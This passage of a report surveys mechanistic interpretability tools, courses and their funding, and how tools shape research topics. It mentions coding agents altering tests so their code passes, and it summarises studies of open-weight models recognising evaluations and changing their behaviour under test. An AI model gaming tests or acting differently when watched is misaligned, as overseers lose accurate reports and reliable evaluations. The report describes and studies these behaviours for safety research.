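- BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from an organisation that runs AI safety courses, makes TransformerLens and induction heads core material and indirect object identification optional.
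- *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a short tutorial, looks for induction heads with the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which the model should continue with "Hart".
- The teaching site of the Bau Lab, David Bau's group at Northeastern, has a chapter on induction heads.

The repetition is practical because the models run on cheap hardware and learners can use published answers to tell a coding mistake from a surprising result. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes a process that favours such topics, since it involves choosing something concrete, then replicating and understanding it before turning it into exercises.

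In Anthropic's 2021 exercises on Transformer Circuits, readers choose the individual weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out an algorithm. *Week 6* of a course by MAIA, a student group at MIT, consists of newer readings on attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders. It ends with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one defence among several.

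### How many people the courses reach

ARENA had about 280 applications for its sixth round, about 370 for its seventh (January and February 2026) and 571 for its eighth (May and June). It scheduled a ninth for October and November. Twenty-six people finished the eighth round, so most people who want to learn the material have to study it alone. Kaieda counted 1,223 stars and 777 forks (users' own copies) for the GitHub repository in August 2026. Neither figure measures how many people completed an exercise.

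Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the programme:

| Skill | Seventh round | Eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |

The gains are large, but there was no comparison group, and participants rated themselves at the end of an intensive course they had enjoyed. They had also just practised identifying a circuit on a known example. Some participants in the eighth round reported completing only about half of the interpretability week's material.

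There is less evidence on careers. Six of the 26 had secured full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before the programme began. Two others were in hiring processes that arose from their time there. Past participants have gone on to jobs at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, or to research programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. In the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, 52% of presentations featured interpretability. That figure is almost three years old, and it doesn't show how many of the presenters had learned from ARENA.

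Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded the programme. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, and its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records another of £817,200, about $1 million. It also supported the eighth round.

The written course still relies heavily on McDougall, who wrote new interpretability exercises and an entire new chapter on alignment science. In early 2026, McDougall didn't plan to write more in the short to medium term and invited others to contribute. Two other staff members, David Quarel and James Hindmarch, wrote new material on reinforcement learning and AI control for the eighth round. ARENA also hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026.

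### Three maintainers of TransformerLens

On the Manifund page for TransformerLens, McDougall called the library invaluable to the creation of ARENA. Another supporter counted more than 500 public GitHub repositories that depended on it, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. For most of its history, one person at a time has been responsible for the library.

Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 and later stopped working on it. In March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote SAELens, asked Bryce Meyer to take over. Meyer was a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience and no research background. He started part-time in April. In the first month he dealt with every open pull request (a proposed code change), many of which had been waiting a long time, and merged about 30 from around 20 contributors.

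Updates to the library had also been breaking users' code. A project written for version 1.0 could fail on version 1.17 because someone had renamed a key, and Meyer couldn't tell how many such changes there had been. He promised that from version 2.0 on, old code would keep working until the next major version. He also removed a recently added class for using SAEs and directed its users to SAELens, so that only one project had to maintain that code.

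Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year, which required money. In 2025, he asked for it on Manifund:

- $10,000 for two months of his own work on TransformerBridge, the wrapper that became the basis of version 3
- $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he mentored
- a full goal of $30,000, enough for Meyer to manage the library for the rest of 2025

Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months and disclosed that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit from the work. Austin Chen added a small donation. In a later update, Meyer reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. By then, a beta of version 3 covered about 90% of the ways people used version 2.

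Meyer's $10,000 works out to $60,000 a year, which is low for an engineer with his experience. The full $30,000 goal was also small next to ARENA's 2025 grant, which was about 33 times as large. The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because ARENA has to house and teach dozens of people, but supporting a library that the course depends on would cost comparatively little.

Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer at a previous job, began contributing in autumn 2025. Meyer needed to step back, and Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, two months before the release of version 3. The handover went well, partly because the two had overlapped for several months and Meyer remained available to answer questions. But both changes of maintainer depended on someone knowing a suitable engineer who was free. Larson's release announcement gives detailed technical plans for the next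 year but doesn't mention funding.

### Who pays for the other tools

Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia and the SAELens library are part of Decode Research, which is funded by grants and donations. Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Small donations seem to be a minor source of funding. Decode's donation page, *Decode: Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more*, lists one donor, SAELens co-author David Chanin.

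Neuronpedia has several funders, which protects it if one withdraws. EA Funds, a grant-making organisation, is replacing one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund's main areas include technical AI safety, which covers Neuronpedia's work. However, it plans to concentrate on early-stage funding, while Neuronpedia, which has more than 5 TB of data, mainly needs steady money for servers and staff.

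NDIF has a much larger and more predictable budget. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the project. The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's copy of the government record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF commits the money in stages, starting with $1,609,400 and reaching $6,191,643 in total by August 2025, which leaves about $2.8 million of the $9 million.

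The $9 million award comes to $187,500 a month over four years, compared with the $5,000 a month that Meyer requested. The award has to cover far more than a library, including shared access to very large models and a national training programme. NDIF is developing the training with a network of 63 universities and colleges, and plans to include online modules, course materials and workshops.

Laboratories and government institutes can pay for tools from their own budgets, usually because their own researchers need them:

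| Project | Who looks after it | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Larson, with volunteers | Manifund donors in 2025 |
| Neuronpedia, SAELens | Decode Research | philanthropic grants, Anthropic, donations |
| nnsight, NDIF | Northeastern University | NSF, until April 2028 |
| vLLM-Lens | UK AI Security Institute | the institute |
| Public HeadVis code | nobody at Anthropic | none for upkeep |

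An employer can stop supporting a tool as soon as its own researchers move on. For example, nobody maintains Lucid or PySvelte any longer. Outsiders can continue an abandoned project if its code is public, as the developers of CircuitsVis did with the ideas in PySvelte. A hosted service is harder to keep running, because someone also has to pay for the GPUs. If NDIF's award ended without a replacement, people could still run nnsight, but those without large machines would lose access to Llama 405B.

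Even a maintained tool can break when the software it depends on changes. The silent bugs after Transformers 4.54 came from a change that interpretability developers hadn't made and couldn't prevent. Courses have the same problem, but they depend on more packages at once. McDougall presents tested notebooks as one of ARENA's main advantages, yet when Kaieda installed the requirements by hand, two of the packages for the SAE exercises, `sae-lens` and `sae-vis`, were missing. Kaieda recommends ARENA's own installation script, or Google Colab for anyone who only wants to try an exercise.

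### Coding agents

By 2026, maintainers had to write for coding agents as well as people. NDIF's current release of nnsight includes installable instructions for the agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A file called `CLAUDE.md` directs an agent to the right documentation for its task. This is useful because nnsight's design has changed so much, and an agent that learned from old examples might still write code for the tuples that layers used to return.

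ARENA used to tell learners to do the exercises without AI assistance, but McDougall now generally encourages them to use language models to move faster and to complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Kaieda liked working alongside Claude Code, particularly for testing questions that went beyond the exercises. Learners who work this way risk skipping the practice they need to notice an agent's mistakes. One of the new exercises addresses this by having learners explain mechanistically why a steering experiment fails.

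Maintainers have so far saved the most work on supporting new models. Larson planned for contributors to supply only the name of a Hugging Face architecture and for Claude to draft the adapter, with full automation as a possible later goal. Claude helped expand support to more than 140 architecture families by September, a real gain for a project with so little money.

Checking the adapters hasn't become easier to the same extent. If a careful check takes an hour, 140 adapters need three and a half working weeks, and a new version of Transformers can mean repeating some of that work. Automated comparison with Hugging Face's outputs catches many errors, but not a hook with the wrong name. McDougall also warns that agents write decent first drafts but may then alter the tests to make their code pass. A maintainer who lets an agent write both the adapter and its tests therefore has little protection.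 It is safer to keep the tests outside the agent's control and have a person review any change to them.

When code is easier to write, people may also start new tools instead of improving existing ones. vLLM-Lens, nnsight and interp-engine already offer three ways to read activations from vLLM, each with its own names, documentation and bugs. Some duplication is useful for cross-checking results, but agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if the same coding model wrote both, because both may contain the same mistake.

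Agents will probably help small projects more than they harm them if maintainers spend the saved time on review. Researchers can't assume this review has happened, so tests with known answers matter most for recently added architectures.

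## How the tools have shaped which questions get studied

Many interpretability papers are about GPT-2, sparse dictionaries or the residual stream, and good free tools exist for all three. The tools may have drawn researchers to these topics, or researchers may have built tools for work they already wanted to do. Tools shaped the research only if the same people, with the same interests and money, would have studied other questions with different tools.

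### How a tool could change the choice of topic

A tool can make one experiment much cheaper than another. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025), a study of three language models, gives the size of the graph that a circuit-finding method has to search in each:

| Model | Parameters | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 million | 158 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 758 | 810,703 |
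| Llama 2 | 6.5 billion | 1,058 | 1,592,881 |

Exact patching takes a separate run for each connection. Llama 2 has 49 times as many connections as GPT-2 small and about 76 times as many parameters, so a full search takes very roughly 3,700 times as much computation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every effect in the same few passes, regardless of the graph's size, which reduces the ratio to about 76. Adding attribution patching to a library therefore favours work on larger models.

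Researchers can also get into the habit of using the model they learned on. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the ARENA course will replace the 2024 Gemma Scope dictionaries in its exercises with the new ones. Learners will finish the course with working code for Gemma 3, and many will probably use it in their first project even if another model would suit their question better.

Researchers write papers about shared models and dictionaries because using them makes results comparable. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to continue a span of years with a later year. Goodfire chose the task because other researchers had already worked out the circuit, which is a sound reason, but the choice also led to another paper on GPT-2 small.

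The available tools can have a large effect on what researchers study. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) accounted for 62% of the 3,074 results, and BERT alone accounted for 30%. Graichen and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT's early release, and also to its good performance and suitability for many questions.

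A topic's growth after a tool's release is weak evidence that the tool caused it, because funding, research fashions and models change at the same time. The order of events is better evidence about the tools' influence, as are cases where a topic shrank although its tools were still available.

### Small models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far interpretability research lags behind the best available models. They identified the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 papers from a 2024 survey by Ferrando and colleagues, then compared these models by their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40%.

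Meta released the first Llama models that month. Only a small group of researchers then moved to models that scored 70% or more, which suggests that a lack of better models was not the only reason most had used weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap "may also be due to engineering and infrastructural barriers". They were building NDIF to remove those barriers, so they had an interest in this explanation, though they word it cautiously.

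The survey can't separate the effect of infrastructure from other causes. Papers take months to write, so some of the 2023 papers must have been started before Llama existed. The 40% threshold also measures a model's ability, not its size or cost. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model scores around chance, so a paper about it counts towards the 60.6% even though running the model takes a large GPU. Researchers who chose Pythia for its checkpoints were influenced by a shared resource, but not by the difficulty of running a bigger model.

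*Frontier Lag* (2026), a newer and much larger count, covers AI evaluation in general. It uses a capability index called ECI to compare the main model in each paper with the best model available at the time. The gap nearly tripled, from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. The calculation covers 12,526 papers, about two thirds of those from the period, because the main model's score was unavailable for the rest.

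People who evaluate a model usually need only its outputs, which they can buy from the developer without hooks or GPUs. Their papers still fell behind, so slow publication, prices and habit can produce a lag even without a shortage of interpretability tools. The gap could also have widened without authors becoming slower, because the gap in points is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If the delay stayed at ten months while progress sped up from one point a month to two, the gap would grow from 10 points to 20.

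Researchers also have a scientific reason to study small models. Accounting for every attention head means checking 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama 2, whichever library they use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) accepts that simple tasks and small models make valuable testbeds, but warns that the findings may not carry over to realistic settings. It also attributes such technical weaknesses to the field's incentives, another explanation that doesn't depend on tools.

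Few groups have the hardware to study models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which convincingly explains why such work is scarce. Infrastructure explains less well why someone would choose GPT-2 small over an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which runs on one good GPU. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models handle statements that contradict known facts. The replication used TransformerLens to run the experiments on the original study's models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then on Llama 3.1 8B. It used the two older models because the earlier paper had, even though the library also supported the larger one.

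### When larger models behave differently

A preference for small models does the most harm where a larger model would give a different answer. For example, Read and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They found it in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. In GLM-5, which has about 750 billion, they found evaluation gaming, meaning that the model changed its behaviour in tests. They did not find the same in smaller models, so a researcher limited to one GPU might have concluded that open-weight models don't do this.

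The difference may be one of degree. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that awareness A follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

A = cNᵅ

Here c and α are constants. A model ten times as large has 10ᵅ times the awareness, whatever the starting size, so awareness does not suddenly appear at a particular size. Smaller models may therefore be useful for studying how it begins. But a probe can detect information that a model never acts on, so this result is compatible with what Read and colleagues saw.

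The prompt also affects whether models show evaluation awareness. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open-weight models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test, even in scenarios designed to tempt an AI agent into harmful behaviour. The plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the setting did. Removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models. Kimi K2.5 also differs from smaller models in its training data and methods, so its parameter count may not be the reason for its behaviour. Large models are still worth studying whatever the reason, because researchers can only explain the behaviour if they have a model that shows it.

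### Sparse dictionaries before and after Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope may well have drawn research towards itself. Before its release in July 2024, anyone who wanted SAEs for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model had to train them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes the cost of training SAEs and labelling their latents as a barrier, particularly for academics, so a free set probably made the most difference at universities.

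Projects as different as AxBench, MIB and circuit-tracer then used Gemma 2 and its dictionaries. They might have gone ahead with another model, but they would have needed another source of dictionaries.

However, interest in SAEs came before the release of Gemma Scope. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Those priorities led to Gemma Scope, and they may have influenced what outside researchers studied as much as the release did.

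In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream h with a sparse probe on a few SAE latents f:

dense score = w · h + b

sparse score = Σ vᵢfᵢ + c, summed over k chosen latents

The dense probe has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, while the best sparse probe had about 20. The team expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because having fewer weights makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

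The training set had 4,046 prompts. A separate set of 3,850 came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that were absent from training. It also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The results went against SAEs:

- The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training set.
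- A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

SAEs helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

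Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They thought their own result was too weak to justify the change alone, and also cited negative results on unlearning, steering and other kinds of probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs first looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that these researchers wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but the gains kept disappearing when they searched hard for a strong alternative. The two probing projects aren't independent evidence, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

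DeepMind's change of direction counts against the strong claim that tools determine which questions researchers study. The team had made the largest set of SAEs and could easily use them, but it moved to other work when the results were disappointing. On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader shift from reverse-engineering whole models to practical problems where it could measure progress.

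Probing has a similar history. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models among the syntax papers from 2022 and 11 among those from 2023, after an influential critique by Belinkov. Probes took no more compute or effort than before. Part of the drop came from researchers moving to newer models, but probing also became less common across the whole collection.

DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, hoping others would find it useful. University groups choosing a topic in 2026 could therefore download far more dictionaries than before, for a method that their main supplier no longer treated as a research priority. If the available tools shape which topics get studied, we would expect outside groups to keep publishing on SAEs for longer than the results alone would justify. Continued work wouldn't prove that the tools were the cause, because Smith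 and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained failures and want more research on SAEs' flaws.

Older tools may be part of the reason the field turned to dictionaries. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence from InceptionV1, the image model many of them shared, partly because their interpretability tools were weak. They concluded that neurons were tangled and trained dictionaries to untangle them. Tigges and colleagues also trace the interest in learned features to the belief that neurons were too complex to study directly.

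If both accounts are right, one model and a few visualisation methods determined what researchers studied for years. But both come from the same company, and researchers believed in superposition partly because of Anthropic's toy models, not only because of InceptionV1.

### The activations that fast engines expose

vLLM-Lens and Goodfire's modified version of SGLang expose only the residual stream, so they would probably encourage research on probes and steering rather than circuits.

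In this case the demand clearly came before the tools. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wanted to run probes and steering on very large models, but found that existing libraries were too slow or couldn't run the models. Goodfire wanted activations for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both groups exposed the part of the model they needed, which was also the easiest part to expose.

The preference also predates the engines. Graichen and colleagues classified 140 of the papers they examined as mechanistic, all from before August 2025. Most of these analysed fully trained models through global representations such as the residual stream. TransformerLens had offered hooks on every attention head since 2022, so the researchers could have studied smaller components. Only 19% of studies used interventions, which the libraries also make easy.

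An older default in Transformers may still have played a role. Its built-in option let people read the residual stream without writing hooks, and those who had learned that way would have found the first fast engines familiar.

interp-engine, which also exposes attention activations, now offers a partial test. If limited access was holding back circuit research on large models, such work should increase over the next year or two. A lack of growth would be harder to interpret, because the engine doesn't provide gradients.

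### Vision and other kinds of model

Most mechanistic interpretability research now studies language models, and most of the tools are built for them. Prisma, an open-source toolkit that Sonia Joseph and colleagues released in 2025, offers hooks, SAE training and pretrained SAEs for vision and video transformers. Its developers argued that good tools and pretrained dictionaries had helped research on language models, and that the lack of them had held back research on vision models.

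Earlier history suggests that research interests shaped the tools instead. Vision researchers had Lucid in 2018 and OpenAI Microscope in 2020, before comparable tools existed for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the modern circuits programme to work on image models, which researchers later extended to language. They made this move even though they had to build new tools, most likely because language models were becoming more capable and more important. The vision tools declined after this shift, as Lucid went without updates.

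Research communities, as well as software, shape which questions get studied. Researchers in language processing and computer vision often asked related questions with similar methods but treated them as separate subjects. A toolkit like Prisma can make a method from one field usable in the other, but it can't provide the reviewers, collaborators and jobs that draw people to a topic.

Counting vision papers before and after Prisma, with an adjustment for the growth of interpretability as a whole, would test its effect. The available evidence is more indirect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests whether people can locate and describe the features behind a vision model's decisions. Because the comparison needed models of equal size, almost all its models are the size of ViT-B, which has about 86 million parameters, close to GPT-2 small. Small models evidently appeal to vision researchers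 too, even without TransformerLens to encourage their use.

Models that are already widely studied also tend to attract more study. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of methods and tools, covers only language models that generate text one token at a time, because they are among the most widely used and studied. A newcomer who relies on such a survey will learn about methods for these models and will probably start by studying them.

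### Tractable questions with too few tools

If tools do influence topics, some questions should remain neglected even though researchers could answer them with known methods. The literature suggests several:

- **Other languages.** *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* notes that most work on labelling model components uses English text and that nobody knows how well the results carry over. Open models already handle many languages, and hooks work the same way in all of them. Researchers lack dictionaries and labels based on a wider range of text.
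- **Grammar that depends on meaning.** Graichen and colleagues found far more work on parts of speech and agreement than on negation, ellipsis or the reference of pronouns. They describe the popular topics as relatively easy to study with existing language-processing tools, especially in English. Activation patching suits the neglected ones too, but someone has to write pairs of sentences that differ in just one respect.
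- **Descriptions of visual features.** The experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* relied on outside models to judge whether people's descriptions were plausible, because vision models offer no reliable way to match a description to an internal feature. A direct test would also help to show whether the findings hold above ViT-B size.
- **Networks trained by reinforcement learning.** *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* reports little earlier research on SAEs outside language models. It applied them to a small network that learns which action to take. They found interpretable features but also many latents that never fired, so the training methods need adapting.
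- **Cheaper dictionaries.** Smith and colleagues ask whether a much less expensive method could produce SAEs of acceptable quality. Researchers who use SAEs to explore a model, and don't expect to find its one true set of concepts, could accept some loss of quality in return.
- **Models other than transformers.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Patching works on any network that a researcher can hook, but a tool for reading attention patterns is no help with a recurrent layer.

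testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work on neurons but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to models whose architectures labs keep secret. A better library wouldn't settle that question, because the labs would first have to give researchers access.
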